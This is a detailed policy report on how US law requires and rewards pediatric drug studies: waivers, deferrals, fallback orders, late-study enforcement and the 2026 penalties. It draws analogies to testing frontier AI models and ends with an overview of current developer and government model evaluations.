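| Reasonable attempts to make a suitable form for an age group have failed (partial waiver only) | None through June 2010 |

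The ground in the Laviv row applies only if both of its conditions are met. FDA has historically treated 50,000 patients as a substantial number of children. A drug for fewer children still needs studies if it would improve on existing treatments or if doctors need more options for the condition.

Some waivers also make information public. When FDA grants one because of evidence that a drug would probably be unsafe or ineffective in children, the labeling must include that evidence. A sponsor that seeks a waiver because it cannot make a form of the drug suitable for children must explain why, and FDA publishes the explanation if it grants the waiver.

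A deferral leaves the duty in place but lets the sponsor submit its results after FDA approves the drug. FDA may grant one if the drug is ready for approval in adults before the pediatric studies are finished, if those studies should wait for more safety or effectiveness data, or for another appropriate reason, such as an unfinished children's formulation. The sponsor must supply a study plan, a timeline and evidence that it is working diligently. It then reports its progress every year, and FDA publishes the reports. A sponsor that needs more time must ask at least 90 days before the deadline.

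Deferring pediatric studies until after a drug is approved for adults is hard to avoid. Otherwise, adults would have to wait for a drug that was ready for them, or children would have to enter trials before anyone knew enough about its risks. But once FDA has approved the drug for adults, it can no longer withhold that approval to get the pediatric studies done, and late studies became a persistent problem.

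### Rare diseases and cancer

PREA exempts any use that has orphan designation, a status FDA gives to treatments for rare diseases. The exemption applies to the use, not the drug, so a company seeking approval of a drug for both a rare disease and a common one must still conduct pediatric studies for the common one.

Some companies stretched the exemption. A disease that is common in adults may be rare in children, so a sponsor could get orphan designation for the pediatric patients alone. It could then apply to sell the drug to adults without doing the pediatric studies that PREA would normally have required. *FDA Finalizes Guidance Closing Pediatric Study Loophole* (Mezher, 2018) reports that FDA decided to stop granting such designations for common diseases.

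The requirement also missed some cancer drugs. A drug for an adult cancer that children do not get would ordinarily qualify for a waiver, even if it acted on a molecule that also drives a childhood cancer. Congress closed this gap in 2017 for adult cancer drugs with a new active ingredient, effective for original applications submitted on or after August 18, 2020. If FDA considers such a drug's molecular target substantially relevant to a pediatric cancer, the sponsor must investigate the drug in children, even if it has orphan designation. The investigation covers dosing, safety and early signs of effectiveness, which is less than a full assessment.

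In February 2026, Congress expanded FDA's authority with the Mikaela Naylon Give Kids a Chance Act. FDA can now also direct pediatric trials of cancer drugs in combination, according to Kids v Cancer's *One Pager of the Mikaela Naylon Give Kids a Chance Act*.

The duty to test these cancer drugs now depends on how the drug works rather than on the disease its maker intends it to treat. A testing rule for frontier AI models would probably also need to depend on what a model can do rather than on the uses its developer names.

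### Why pay for what the law can require?

A sponsor can earn the six months of exclusivity for studies that PREA already requires. FDA must issue a written request that covers the studies before the sponsor submits any reports on them, and the studies must meet the request's terms.

One reason to keep both laws is that each covers studies that the other does not.

| | Reward | Requirement for new drugs |
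|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | Any that may benefit children, including uses not approved for adults | Only the uses the sponsor claims |
| A new use added later | No second full reward | A new duty to study it |
| Most biological medicines | Since 2010 | From the start |
| Rare diseases | Yes | Generally exempt |
| Can the sponsor refuse? | Yes | Only with a waiver |

That does not explain why the public should pay when a study falls under both laws. One trial of the diabetes drug described earlier returned about $134 million to the sponsor. If PREA would have led to such a trial anyway, patients and insurers get nothing extra for the six months of higher prices.

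FDA said in its 2023 draft guidance that, once the guidance became final, it would no longer expect to issue written requests solely for studies that PREA already requires. *Dual draft guidances outline FDA vision for pediatric drug development, exclusivity* (Schmitt, 2023) quotes FDA's reasoning that PREA had increased pediatric labeling even without the added incentive, so the agency should reserve the reward for sponsors that do more than the law requires. A company could still qualify by, for example, studying an additional disease in children.

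It is unclear how much this would change. FDA Law Blog quotes FDA as saying that it has "at times" issued requests solely for required studies. BIO (2023), a biotechnology trade group, told FDA that the agency had done so routinely.

*Commenters push back on FDA's plans for PREA compliance, pediatric exclusivity* (Craven, 2023) collects companies' objections. Eli Lilly disputed FDA's evidence, arguing that nobody could isolate what either law had achieved because both had been in effect together. This is a reasonable objection to giving PREA most of the credit, but the 67 submissions that FDA attributed to the 1998 rule alone suggest that a requirement can produce at least some studies without a reward.

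BIO argued that FDA would require a study only if it expected the drug to benefit children, which is also the test for a written request. That may be true, but it shows only that the study is worth doing. The dispute is over whether the sponsor needs a reward to do it. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, another trade group, cited statutory language under which a written request may consist of studies that PREA requires. The word "may" allows FDA to issue such requests but does not obviously oblige it to.

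AbbVie's objection, that FDA's policy could favor a company that develops a drug for fewer diseases, is harder to answer. PREA requires a company that develops a drug for every relevant disease in adults to study each of those diseases in children. The company would then have no additional studies to offer and could not earn the reward. A company that had developed the same drug for fewer diseases might still qualify by studying one of the others.

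The reward could also make deferred studies more punctual, because a sponsor must meet the written request's deadline to earn exclusivity. The effect is probably limited, since finishing years early earns the sponsor nothing extra. A reward that shrank with delay would do more to encourage punctuality.

The National Organization for Rare Disorders accepted that FDA's change might be justified in many cases but wanted drugs for rare diseases to remain eligible.

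In October 2025, Sutter (2025) reported in *US FDA Plan To Limit Studies Eligible For Pediatric Exclusivity* that industry and the rare-disease group were still criticizing the plan, which FDA had not yet adopted. It is unclear whether FDA has adopted it since. The 2023 draft does not bind the agency or companies, and the statute still lets required studies earn the reward.

### One expiry date for both laws

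Congress had also linked the reward and the requirement politically. The Senate committee approved the PREA bill 21 to 0 in March 2003, but only after voting 11 to 10 for an amendment by Senator Judd Gregg. The amendment made FDA's new power last only as long as the reward, which was due to expire on October 1, 2007.

The majority said that matching dates would keep both tools available. The six senators who had criticized the court ruling disagreed. They wrote that adults could count on FDA to require drug trials without Congress having to renew that power every five years, and that children should have the same protection. They feared that a future Congress would weaken the requirement or let it lapse. They also suggested that some supporters of the amendment saw it as a way to guarantee the reward's renewal.

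With the two laws linked, anyone who ended the reward because of its cost would have ended the requirement too, and drug companies could not let the requirement expire without losing their six months. Congress renewed both laws in 2007 and made both permanent in 2012, strengthening the requirement each time. The senators' fears did not come true, but this does not prove that the link helped. Pediatric testing had broad support, as the 21 to 0 vote shows, and Congress might have renewed the requirement without the link.

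### The European alternative

The European Union combines the reward and the requirement more directly. As the Institute of Medicine described the system in 2012, a sponsor had to submit a pediatric investigation plan when its first, small trials in adults ended. Without a plan, the European Medicines Agency would not accept an application to sell the drug. A sponsor that carried out its agreed plan could get a six-month extension of its patent-like protection. Europe therefore routinely rewards required studies, a practice that FDA's draft guidance would largely end in the United States.

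The European requirement was also broader. It covered drugs for rare diseases, and when writing the plan, a company had to consider every condition and age group in which the drug might be useful. European law had no equivalent of the US waiver for impracticable studies, so a company could have to run a study in Europe that FDA had waived. The European pediatric committee made binding decisions, while its FDA counterpart advised the staff who reviewed each drug.

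A company that must plan its pediatric studies this early may have to revise them later, because the first trials in adults show little about whether a drug works. In early 2012, the US system had the opposite problem, because FDA did not formally assess a sponsor's pediatric plan until the marketing application arrived. Later that year, Congress moved this step up to just after mid-stage trials. By then a sponsor has better evidence about dose and effect, but it has also had longer to build its program around adults.

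## From a refused request to a compulsory study for drugs already on sale

FDA has leverage over the sponsor of a new drug because the sponsor needs its approval. The sponsor of a drug already on sale has that approval, so it can turn down a written request and keep selling the drug. PREA has a separate procedure for these drugs. It ends in a fallback order, in which FDA requires the sponsor to study the drug in children.

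### The procedure in the 2003 law

The Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions described the procedure in June 2003, but the bill changed before it became law in December. Under Public Law 108-155, the enacted version, and BPCA, the steps for a conventional drug were:

1. FDA issues a written request for a pediatric study.
2. The sponsor refuses or fails to answer in time. It has 180 days if the drug still has patent or market protection. If the drug has none, FDA treats 30 days of silence as a refusal.
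3. FDA looks for someone else to pay. It can refer a protected drug to the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a nonprofit that raises private money to support the agency's research. It can refer an older drug to NIH itself.
4. Within 60 days of determining that no company will agree, FDA certifies whether there is enough money for the study. If there is not, it can move on. If there is, it must wait at least 270 days and then certify that nobody has received a contract or grant.
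5. FDA makes findings about the risk to children and the need for the study.
6. FDA notifies the sponsor by letter and offers it a chance to respond in writing and to meet, possibly with an advisory committee.
7. FDA issues the order, also as a letter, with a date by which the sponsor must submit its pediatric assessment.

The committee's report also lists a request for contract or grant proposals among the conditions for an order. The enacted law has no such condition, so a certified lack of money was enough.

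The findings in step 5 were hard to make. FDA had to find either that a substantial number of children used the drug for its approved uses, or that there was reason to believe the drug would give children a meaningful benefit over existing treatments. In both cases, FDA also had to find that the lack of adequate labeling could pose significant risks to children. This is hard to show for a drug that nobody has studied in children, because the missing study would be the best evidence of the risk. The word "could" helped somewhat, because FDA did not have to prove that any child had been harmed.

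FDA could order studies only of a drug's approved uses, even if it had requested studies of other uses. If the maker of the prostate cancer drug had refused to study it in boys with early puberty, FDA could not have compelled the study. The sponsor could also ask for a waiver, but unlike the sponsor of a new drug, it could not get a full waiver on the ground that the drug offered no meaningful benefit and few children would use it.

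The first four steps did not apply to most biological medicines, which could not yet earn pediatric exclusivity, so FDA had no reward to offer first. For these medicines, FDA only had to make the findings, notify the manufacturer and give it a chance to respond and meet.

### A worked timeline

The table adds up the periods in the 2003 procedure, assuming that the sponsor and FDA each use all the time the law allows.

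| | Protected drug | Drug with no protection left |
|---|---|---|
| FDA issues the written request | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| The sponsor's time to answer runs out | Day 180 | Day 30 |
| FDA's time to certify whether there is money runs out | Day 240 | Day 90 |
| An order becomes possible, if money is lacking | Day 240 | Day 90 |
| An order becomes possible, if there was money but no contract or grant | Day 510 | Day 360 |

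For a protected drug, the longest path takes about 17 months, but only the 270 days are a compulsory wait. A sponsor could refuse within a week and FDA could certify a lack of money the next day, leaving only the findings, the notice and the meeting. The law set no time limit for those steps and no deadline for FDA to decide whether to issue an order.

The study would take much longer than the procedure. GAO's *Pediatric Research* (2011) found that, for 50 drugs companies had studied under BPCA, an average of six years passed between FDA's written request and the end of its review of the results. If a compelled study took as long, FDA would finish its review about seven years after first requesting the study.

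### How Congress shortened it

In 2007 Congress removed the 60-day and 270-day periods from PREA, along with the sponsor's right to a written response and a meeting. FDA still had to send a notice letter. For a conventional drug, the U.S. Code then required the letter to cite a written request for an approved use that the sponsor had refused and FDA had not referred to the Foundation. If the Foundation could not pay for all the studies, BPCA now required FDA to consider issuing an order, but FDA could decline.

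Congress also relaxed the findings. Any one of these is now enough:

- A substantial number of children use the drug for its approved uses, and adequate pediatric labeling could benefit them.
- There is reason to believe that the drug would give children a meaningful benefit over existing treatments in at least one approved use.
- The lack of adequate pediatric labeling could pose a risk to children.

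FDA therefore no longer has to find a risk in every case, and when it does rely on risk, the risk need not be significant. The definition of a meaningful benefit, which in 2003 required that the drug "would" represent a significant improvement, now requires only that it "could" represent an improvement.

The 2012 amendments went further and removed the notice letter, so FDA can order a study of a drug already on sale without first requesting it and being refused. The U.S. Code's *Research into pediatric uses for drugs and biological products* now provides that FDA "may (by order in the form of a letter)" require the assessment if it makes one of the three findings. This wording appears to be still in force, since the February 2026 changes described earlier concern cancer drugs and penalties.

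PolicyRisk's *Title 21, §355a*, a summary of the exclusivity law, explains that if a company does not do the requested studies and they are still needed, FDA can require an assessment or put the drug on a list for study.

### Finding someone else to pay

GAO reported in 2007 that sponsors had refused 41 written requests for studies of protected drugs from 2002 through 2005, and that FDA had referred nine of those requests to the Foundation. The Foundation had not funded any of the nine studies by the end of 2005. FDA refers a request only when it believes the studies are still warranted, which may explain why it did not refer some of the other 32.

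The Foundation had raised $4.13 million for pediatric drug studies. Li and colleagues found a median cost of $12.3 million per written request, at which the nine referrals would have cost about $111 million. The Foundation had raised about $300 million over ten years for all its work, but donors had restricted most of it to particular projects. Donors may also have been reluctant to pay for pediatric studies of a drug that a company was still selling under patent.

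By 2011 the Foundation had stopped raising money for these studies. It had helped pay for studies of two protected drugs, but NIH had started those studies before the 2007 renewal. FDA had not referred any protected drug to the Foundation since the renewal. The Institute of Medicine noted in 2012 that the Foundation's website listed the effort as a past program.

Public money did more for older drugs. NIH identifies pediatric research needs, and FDA can then send a written request to every company that makes a drug, including generic manufacturers. Companies refused almost all of these requests because they usually had no exclusivity to gain. A generic company that paid for a study would also produce information its competitors could use.

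NIH can then hire universities, hospitals or research companies to do the work. GAO found that before the 2007 renewal, FDA had referred 15 refused requests to NIH, which funded studies of 10 of the drugs. By June 2010, NIH had sent FDA results for two of them and had not fully satisfied any request. FDA had referred only two more drugs since the renewal, and NIH had begun funding a study of one. NIH had also funded 12 studies that were not about a particular product.

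The budget explains some of the slow pace. NIH was spending $25 million a year on its BPCA work, including $4.5 million on a center that coordinated the data. Its officials estimated that a trial with about 200 patients would cost almost $10 million over five years, or about $2 million a year. The remaining $20.5 million could fund about ten such trials at once, if NIH spent it on nothing else.

The NIH program did eventually produce results. FDA's *Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act and Pediatric Research Equity Act*, a report to Congress covering July 2015 to June 2020, says FDA approved labeling changes for three older drugs as a result of the program between 2002 and 2016, and for seven more in the next five years. It attributes much of the increase to the Pediatric Trials Network, which NIH established in 2010 through a contract with the Duke Clinical Research Institute. Three of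 the labeling changes since 2016 added information about newborns, whom the reward had largely failed to reach.

Ten drugs in almost two decades is a modest total. It is still more than anyone can credit to the fallback order.

### A power that FDA did not use

GAO found that, as of 2011, FDA had never used the procedure Congress created in 2007 to order a study of a protected drug after its sponsor refused a written request. GAO's previous report, which covered the earlier version of the procedure, found that through 2005 no protected drug was under study after its sponsor had refused. Together, the two reports make it unlikely that FDA issued such an order before 2011.

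It is unclear whether FDA has issued one since. The executive summary of its report for 2015 to 2020 does not mention any, and the introduction describes PREA only as a duty on companies that submit applications. FDA would probably have told Congress if it had started using the power, but the omission is only weak evidence that it had not.

One explanation for the disuse is that the conditions were too demanding, which is plausible for the first few years. The funding condition was probably not the main difficulty, because the Foundation had only $4.13 million and FDA could often have certified that money was lacking, at least where NIH had none to spare. The requirement to find a significant risk was harder to meet. Some of the refused requests may also have covered unapproved uses, for which FDA could not order studies.

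The conditions were easier to meet after 2007, but FDA had few occasions to use them. From the renewal through June 2010, sponsors refused only two of 37 requests for protected drugs, each time saying they could not finish by the deadline. FDA was still deciding whether it needed those studies when GAO reported. The absence of orders in these years is therefore weak evidence of whether the new conditions were workable.

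Weak penalties may also have discouraged FDA from ordering studies of drugs already on sale. If a sponsor ignored an order, FDA could treat the drug as misbranded but could not withdraw its approval. The Institute of Medicine concluded that FDA had limited practical options for compelling a study. Weak penalties cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the same penalties applied when FDA required a study of a new drug but let the company complete it after approval. FDA granted 131 of these deferrals in the same period of less than three years.

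The most favorable explanation is that FDA never needed to issue an order because the threat of one was enough to get companies to agree to its requests. This has some support, because the refusal rate fell from 19 percent in 2002–2005 to 5 percent after 2007, when Congress made orders easier to issue. At the earlier rate, the 37 requests would have led to about seven refusals, and the chance of two or fewer would have been about 2 percent.

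But something other than the fallback order could have caused the drop. Of the 50 drugs with completed BPCA studies in this period, 31 also had to be studied under PREA, and their sponsors had asked for written requests to earn the reward as well. A company that must do a study anyway has little reason to refuse six months of exclusivity for it. If such drugs also made up a growing share of FDA's new requests, refusals would have fallen even if no company feared an order.

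Older drugs are a better test of the threat, because their sponsors usually had no reward to gain. From December 2003 FDA could in principle have ordered studies of these drugs, but sponsors refused almost every request. The test is imperfect, because some refusals may have come before PREA and sponsors could expect NIH to pay for at least some of the studies. Even so, there is little sign that the threat alone persuaded companies to do studies. FDA also does not seem to have pressed the threat. *Written Requests Issued*, FDA's public list of drugs for which it has requested studies, says that a sponsor is "NOT required" to perform them.

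*Kid Tested, FDA Approved* (Joseph 2017) argues from public data that requirements have done more than incentives to bring about pediatric trials. If so, the rule for new drugs presumably accounts for most of the requirements' effect, since FDA had issued no fallback order for a protected drug by 2011.

The most likely explanation combines the first two with the discretion that Congress left to FDA. Orders took work to issue and carried weak penalties, and FDA was not required to issue them. In GAO's diagram of the process after 2007, the process ended if FDA decided not to refer a refused request. The threat of an order may have persuaded some companies, but there is little evidence that it did.

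Thaul writes that one question before Congress in 2007 was why it should reward companies for studies that FDA had the authority to require. For drugs already on sale, a practical answer was that FDA was not using that authority. There is therefore no known US case in which a company refused the reward and FDA then compelled the study.

### Where "last resort" is accurate

The seven senators who objected to the word "backstop" in the June 2003 committee report also rejected, for new drugs, its statement that the sponsors had introduced the bill to let FDA require research "if the voluntary mechanisms fail." Four of the seven, Mike DeWine, Hillary Clinton, Christopher Dodd and Edward Kennedy, were among the bill's five sponsors. The fifth sponsor, Judd Gregg, had submitted the report. The seven added that the committee's description matched neither FDA's stated intent for the 1998 rule nor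 the way FDA had applied it.

The enacted law supports the senators. The requirement to ask first and be refused appears only in the part of PREA about products already on sale. The committee also recognized this difference in parts of its report, for example when it called the requirement "the default, and not the first option" in a passage about marketed drugs. So the two sides disagreed more about how to describe the bill than about what it did. The description still mattered because courts sometimes use such statements to interpret a law, as the judge who struck down the 1998 rule had done.

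The table shows when PREA has let FDA require a study without first asking for it and being refused.

| | 2003–2007 | 2007–2012 | Since 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug, or a new use or form of an existing drug | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conventional drug on sale, approved uses | No | No | Yes |
| Most biological medicines on sale, approved uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The law made compulsion a last resort only for conventional drugs already on sale, and only until July 2012. Since then, FDA has been able to order a study of such a drug even if the sponsor has not refused a request, so if FDA still uses compulsion only as a last resort, it does so by choice. Even before 2012, a drug already on sale could come under the stricter rule for new drugs if its sponsor applied to change it, for example by adding a new use.

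## Late studies and the penalties for them

Sponsors have often been late with the pediatric studies that FDA defers until after approval, and FDA could not fine them for it until 2026.

### From a deferral to a public letter

FDA lists the deferred studies and their due dates in the letter approving the drug for adults. The sponsor can then start selling the drug. Each year, the sponsor must submit a progress report with the date it expects to finish the studies and the reasons it still needs the deferral. Under the U.S. Code, FDA has 90 days to publish each report.

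A sponsor that needs more time can ask for an extension, and FDA has 45 days to answer. The most obvious ground for a deferral is that the drug was ready for adults first, but this does not justify an extension. The other grounds for deferral do, and they give FDA wide discretion. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025) reports that FDA grants about 70 percent of these requests. By 2023, FDA had granted more than 700 extensions and classed 250 studies as delayed.

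The public learns little about why studies are late. FDA's tracking sheet gives reasons as general as "delays involving study participants, sites, and/or management." FDA can also drop a requirement. In 2015 it approved rolapitant for nausea caused by chemotherapy and required two pediatric studies. It modified the requirements in 2019 and released the sponsor from them in 2020, without replacing them or publicly explaining why.

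If a sponsor misses a study's due date without obtaining an extension, FDA must send it a noncompliance letter, a requirement Congress created in 2012. The sponsor has 45 days to reply and may ask for an extension in its reply. FDA posts the letter and the reply on its website, with trade secrets removed, 60 days after sending the letter. McGonigle and colleagues point out that FDA cannot send the letter until the final deadline has passed, although it tracks the trials and often knows long before then that one is behind.

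### How many studies arrived, and when

McGonigle and colleagues examined all 552 novel drugs that FDA's drug center approved from 2011 to 2023. They identified the required pediatric studies and their due dates from the approval letters, then tracked each study in FDA's databases through the end of 2024. FDA removes finished studies from its main database after a year, so they also searched archived copies. They obtained 24 missing due dates through a freedom-of-information request. They counted a study as completed once the sponsor submitted its report, even if FDA had not yet accepted it.

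FDA had required pediatric studies after approval for 179 of the drugs, or 32 percent. Companies later discontinued 13 of these drugs, which left 166 drugs and 338 studies. By the end of 2024, 222 of those studies had come due. Sponsors had completed 122 of the 222 (55 percent), but only 54 (24 percent) by the original deadline. FDA had allowed more time for 126 of the 222 by extending the deadline or accepting a replacement study, which delayed the due date by an average of 2.9 years.

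The sample leaves out pediatric studies that sponsors finished before approval, so it measures how well deferral works, not how well PREA works as a whole.

The table compares the original schedule with what happened. The percentages are estimates that allow for the shorter follow-up of newer drugs.

| | 5 years after approval | 10 years after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Studies that should have been complete | 44.4% | 92.0% |
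| Studies that were complete | 24.8% | 59.5% |
| Drugs that should have had all their studies complete | 30.7% | 90.4% |
| Drugs with new pediatric labeling from the studies | 14.9% | 52.8% |

The 222 studies concerned 117 drugs. By the end of 2024, 64 of the drugs had new pediatric labeling, which came an average of 5.6 years after approval. That average understates the wait because it leaves out the 53 drugs that still had no new labeling. The estimates in the table suggest that it takes nearly ten years for half of the drugs to get new labeling.

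Unfavorable results took longest to reach the label. New labeling came after an average of 5.7 years when the studies supported a first pediatric approval, and 8.3 years when they failed to show that the drug was safe and effective in children. Only seven drugs were in the second group, and their sponsors may have had real trouble finishing the studies, since families have little reason to stay in a trial of a drug that is not helping. But sponsors also have the least reason to hurry when they expect a bad result, and doctors may keep prescribing the drug to children in the meantime.

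Sponsors' motives don't explain all of the delay. Sponsors completed 71 percent of the studies that mainly measured how a drug moves through the body and acts on it, but only 47 percent of those that mainly tested whether it works. They completed 64 percent of studies of drugs for infections and 40 percent of studies of drugs for the nervous system. The penalties for lateness were the same for all of these studies, so the penalties cannot explain the differences. McGonigle and colleagues also note that when FDA sets requirements, it does not take into account that companies compete for the same few patients.

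An older count makes PREA look more successful. GAO found in 2011 that sponsors had completed pediatric studies of at least 80 products under PREA and 50 under BPCA since the 2007 renewal, and that labeling changed for all 130. The most common change was to approve the product for more age groups. But the PREA count can't be compared with the total number of applications subject to the law, because FDA kept no overall data on them and could not give GAO information about some. The Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, disputed GAO's statement that FDA did not track applications, but agreed that the tracking needed to improve.

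The two sets of findings are compatible. A required study is usually informative once a sponsor completes it, and a large share of deferred studies arrive years late or not at all.

### What public letters achieved

FDA announced in August 2013 that it would start posting the noncompliance letters. The first batch was five letters to three companies, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Three of the letters went to Genzyme, which makes drugs for rare diseases. The companies gave various reasons for being late.

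FDA's *Non-Compliance Letters under 505B(d)(1) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* lists the products concerned, with links to the letters and replies. Pharma Now's *FDA's 195-entry PREA table signals tighter pediatric enforcement* (2026) reports that the list had grown to 195 entries by May 2026. That number alone is poor evidence of tighter enforcement, because the list covers almost 13 years, which averages about 15 entries a year. By 2023, FDA had granted more than three times as many extensions as the list has entries, so most late sponsors were given more time.

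Publicity does not seem to have made sponsors much faster. An earlier study, which McGonigle and colleagues cite, used the same methods for drugs approved from 2007 to 2014 and found that sponsors had completed 27 percent of required studies within five years. The figure for drugs approved from 2011 to 2023 was 25 percent. The comparison is rough because the two periods overlap and later requirements may have been harder to meet. The letters may also have shortened some delays that would otherwise have run past ten years. Still, a large improvement would probably have shown up in the five-year figures.

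One reason may be that few of the people whose opinion affects sales see the letters. A parent choosing a treatment is unlikely to check a table of regulatory letters, and a doctor who does will learn that a study is late but not what it would have found.

### The penalties that Congress excluded

Besides sending letters, FDA had a stronger sanction that was hard to use. Until 2026, it could treat a drug as misbranded solely because its sponsor had missed a pediatric requirement, and then ask a court for a seizure or an injunction. It could not withdraw the drug's approval or use the general penalties section of US drug law, which provides for fines and prison.

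These limits go back at least to a 2002 bill that preceded PREA. The Senate committee report on that bill described seizure and injunction as "appropriate enforcement" and ruled out criminal proceedings and withdrawal of approval.

The bar on withdrawal makes sense because withdrawing approval would take a drug away from adults it was helping, over a failure that concerned only children. Any children who were doing well on the drug would lose it too.

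The same reasoning counts against seizure, but Congress left that penalty available. Adult patients would lose access to a seized drug just as they would if it lost approval, so FDA had good reason not to seize a useful medicine over a late study. An injunction is more flexible because a court could in principle order a company to finish a study while it kept selling the drug. But FDA would have to sue each late sponsor and persuade a judge that the company, not the difficulty of the trial, was at fault.

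FDA could not fine a company for a late pediatric study, although a fine would have punished the company without taking the drug off pharmacy shelves. The exclusion may have begun as a limit on criminal prosecution, the only penalty the 2002 report mentions. But the excluded section came to include civil fines for companies that fail to carry out required studies of drugs already on sale, so FDA could fine a company for a late study in adults but not for one in children.

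Required postmarketing studies in adults are more often on time than pediatric ones, according to McGonigle and colleagues. The threat of a fine may be part of the reason, but it is hard to say how large a part, because the adult studies also have many more potential participants and are planned to last two or three years, compared with almost six for the pediatric ones.

### What changed in February 2026

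A 2023 House bill and a 2024 Senate bill would have removed the exemption from fines, but neither became law. The change passed in the Mikaela Naylon Give Kids a Chance Act, part of a large spending bill that the president signed on February 3, 2026 (Office of Rep. Michael McCaul, *President Trump Signs McCaul's Give Kids A Chance Act Into Law*, 2026).

FDA can now use the general penalties section against a sponsor that misses a pediatric requirement, but only if the sponsor has shown "a lack of due diligence." It still cannot withdraw the drug's approval over the missed requirement. Because the penalties cover every assessment that PREA requires, they also apply to fallback orders for drugs already on sale. This removes one likely reason that FDA had not used its power to issue those orders.

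The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section sets the criminal penalty for most violations at up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. The maximum is three years and $10,000 for a repeat offense or one committed with intent to defraud. Civil fines are likely to matter more. The House-passed version of the *Mikaela Naylon Give Kids a Chance Act* extended the existing scale of fines for late studies in adults to pediatric requirements. The enacted law has the same sanctions as the House text, so it probably kept this provision.

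On that scale, fines can reach $250,000 per violation and $1 million in a single proceeding. If the violation continues after FDA gives written notice, the fines increase as follows, before any adjustment for inflation.

| Time since FDA's notice | Fine for the period | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–30 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Days 31–60 | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| Days 61–90 | $1 million | $1.75 million |
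| Days 91–330 | $1 million every 30 days | $9.75 million |
| From day 331 | $250,000 | $10 million, the limit for one proceeding |

When FDA sets the amount of a penalty, it must consider whether the company is trying to correct the violation. The company can ask for a hearing and then appeal to a federal court.

These fines are large compared with what a company saves by waiting. Li and colleagues found a median cost of $12.3 million for the studies in a written request. At their discount rate of 8 percent, delaying that spending by a year saves about $0.9 million, while the fines for that year could reach $10 million. The fines are a weaker deterrent to a company that would rather never do the study, because the $10 million limit is below the median cost. But paying them does not end the duty to do the study, and FDA could presumably start another proceeding.

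#### What a sponsor can plead

Before it can impose these penalties, FDA must send a noncompliance letter, give the sponsor 45 days to reply and decide from the reply whether the sponsor lacked due diligence. The law does not define due diligence in this context. A sponsor could plausibly cite slow recruitment, trial sites that dropped out or difficulty making a liquid form of the drug, and FDA has often accepted such explanations when granting extensions. The defense is reasonable because a sponsor may be unable to find enough patients even under threat of a fine. But how well the penalties deter delays depends on whether FDA is willing to reject some of these explanations.

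Lawyers have described the new test differently. *A Closer Look at FDA Policies Included in the Consolidated Appropriations Act*, a summary by the law firm Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, treats a lack of due diligence as a condition for calling the drug misbranded. Karst treats it as a condition only for the new penalties, with seizure and injunction available as before. The wording of the main sanction supports Karst, because it attaches the condition specifically to the penalties section. But a separate paragraph requires FDA to make the due-diligence decision before it may "conclude" that a sponsor failed to meet a requirement. Reading that paragraph literally, a sponsor could argue that FDA must now make the decision before seeking a seizure too. If that is right, the 2026 law made the old sanctions slightly harder to use.

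A company can also escape the penalties by giving up the product, since FDA may not impose them for a drug no longer on the market. Karst describes another route, which relies on the fact that ordinary generic applications do not trigger PREA. A company could seek approval for a generic copy of its own drug, ask FDA to withdraw the original approval and then sell the copy under the old brand name. He knows of no company that has done this. FDA officials once told him that they would probably review such an application if it relied on its own data, but that approving it would raise a policy question they had not settled. The company would also need new studies showing that the copy was equivalent, and the arrangement might raise antitrust problems.

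#### When the penalties apply

The House bill allowed penalties only for failures that occur at least 180 days after enactment. If the final law kept that rule, penalties can apply only to failures that occur on or after August 2, 2026. It is unclear whether they could apply to a study that was already overdue on that date. FDA might argue that the failure continues every day, while a sponsor would reply that it occurred when the deadline passed. The answer could determine whether penalties apply to many of the studies that were late before August.

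As of early December 2026, FDA is not known to have used the new penalties, but this is weak evidence that it is reluctant to do so. Even for a deadline missed on August 2, the letter and the 45 days for a reply would have taken until at least mid-September, and FDA would then have had to weigh the sponsor's explanation. Later use should be easier to track because Congress now requires FDA's reports on the two pediatric laws to list every penalty, settlement or payment, along with the drug, sponsor and amount.

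### What FDA gives up at approval

Even the new fines are small compared with FDA's power, before approval, to keep a drug off the market. The diabetes drug in the study by Li and colleagues had sales of about $4 million a day, so the maximum fine of $10 million equals about two and a half days of sales. For the antibiotic in the same study, it equals more than four months of sales. The maximum does not depend on a drug's value to its sponsor, so the fine is the weakest deterrent for companies with best-selling drugs.

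A regulator that defers a requirement until after a product goes on sale therefore loses most of its leverage, unless the law provides another way to enforce the requirement. Congress took more than 22 years to provide one for PREA. The delay statistics fit this account but do not prove it, because pediatric trials would often run late under any penalties. Deferral is also often hard to avoid, so the lesson is not that FDA should have refused to defer the studies.

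FDA could keep more of its leverage without delaying adult approval for years. It could more often require sponsors to have a suitable pediatric form of the drug ready, or to have started enrolling children, before it approves the drug for adults. Congress could also let FDA act on missed milestones during a trial, while there is still time to add sites or change the design. At present, even if a sponsor has enrolled nobody by the halfway point, FDA sends no noncompliance letter until the final deadline has passed.

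Delays would matter more for AI. A pediatric study that arrives three years late can still help doctors, because they may prescribe the same drug for decades. If a law let a developer release a frontier model before completing its safety evaluations, results that arrived even a year late could describe a model the developer had already replaced.

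## How frontier AI models are tested now, and how much of it is required

FDA can keep a new drug off the market until its sponsor supplies the evidence the agency requires. No US agency has an equivalent power over frontier AI models, because developers do not need approval to release them. The federal government tests models only by agreement with their developers, although its use of export controls in June 2026 took two of Anthropic's models offline. The European Union requires developers to evaluate their most capable models, while California mainly requires them to publish how they test.

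### Tests by developers and governments

Developers do most of the testing themselves. The largest ones write and publish their own safety frameworks, which name the dangerous abilities they test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards they will add if a model has any of them. They usually report some results in a "system card" when they release the model. Developers also choose the tests, and they can revise both the tests and the framework.

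Some developers also let governments test their models. In the United States, the government's testing center is CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). It had already worked with Anthropic and OpenAI, and Carvao (2026) notes in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that this work uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later patched.

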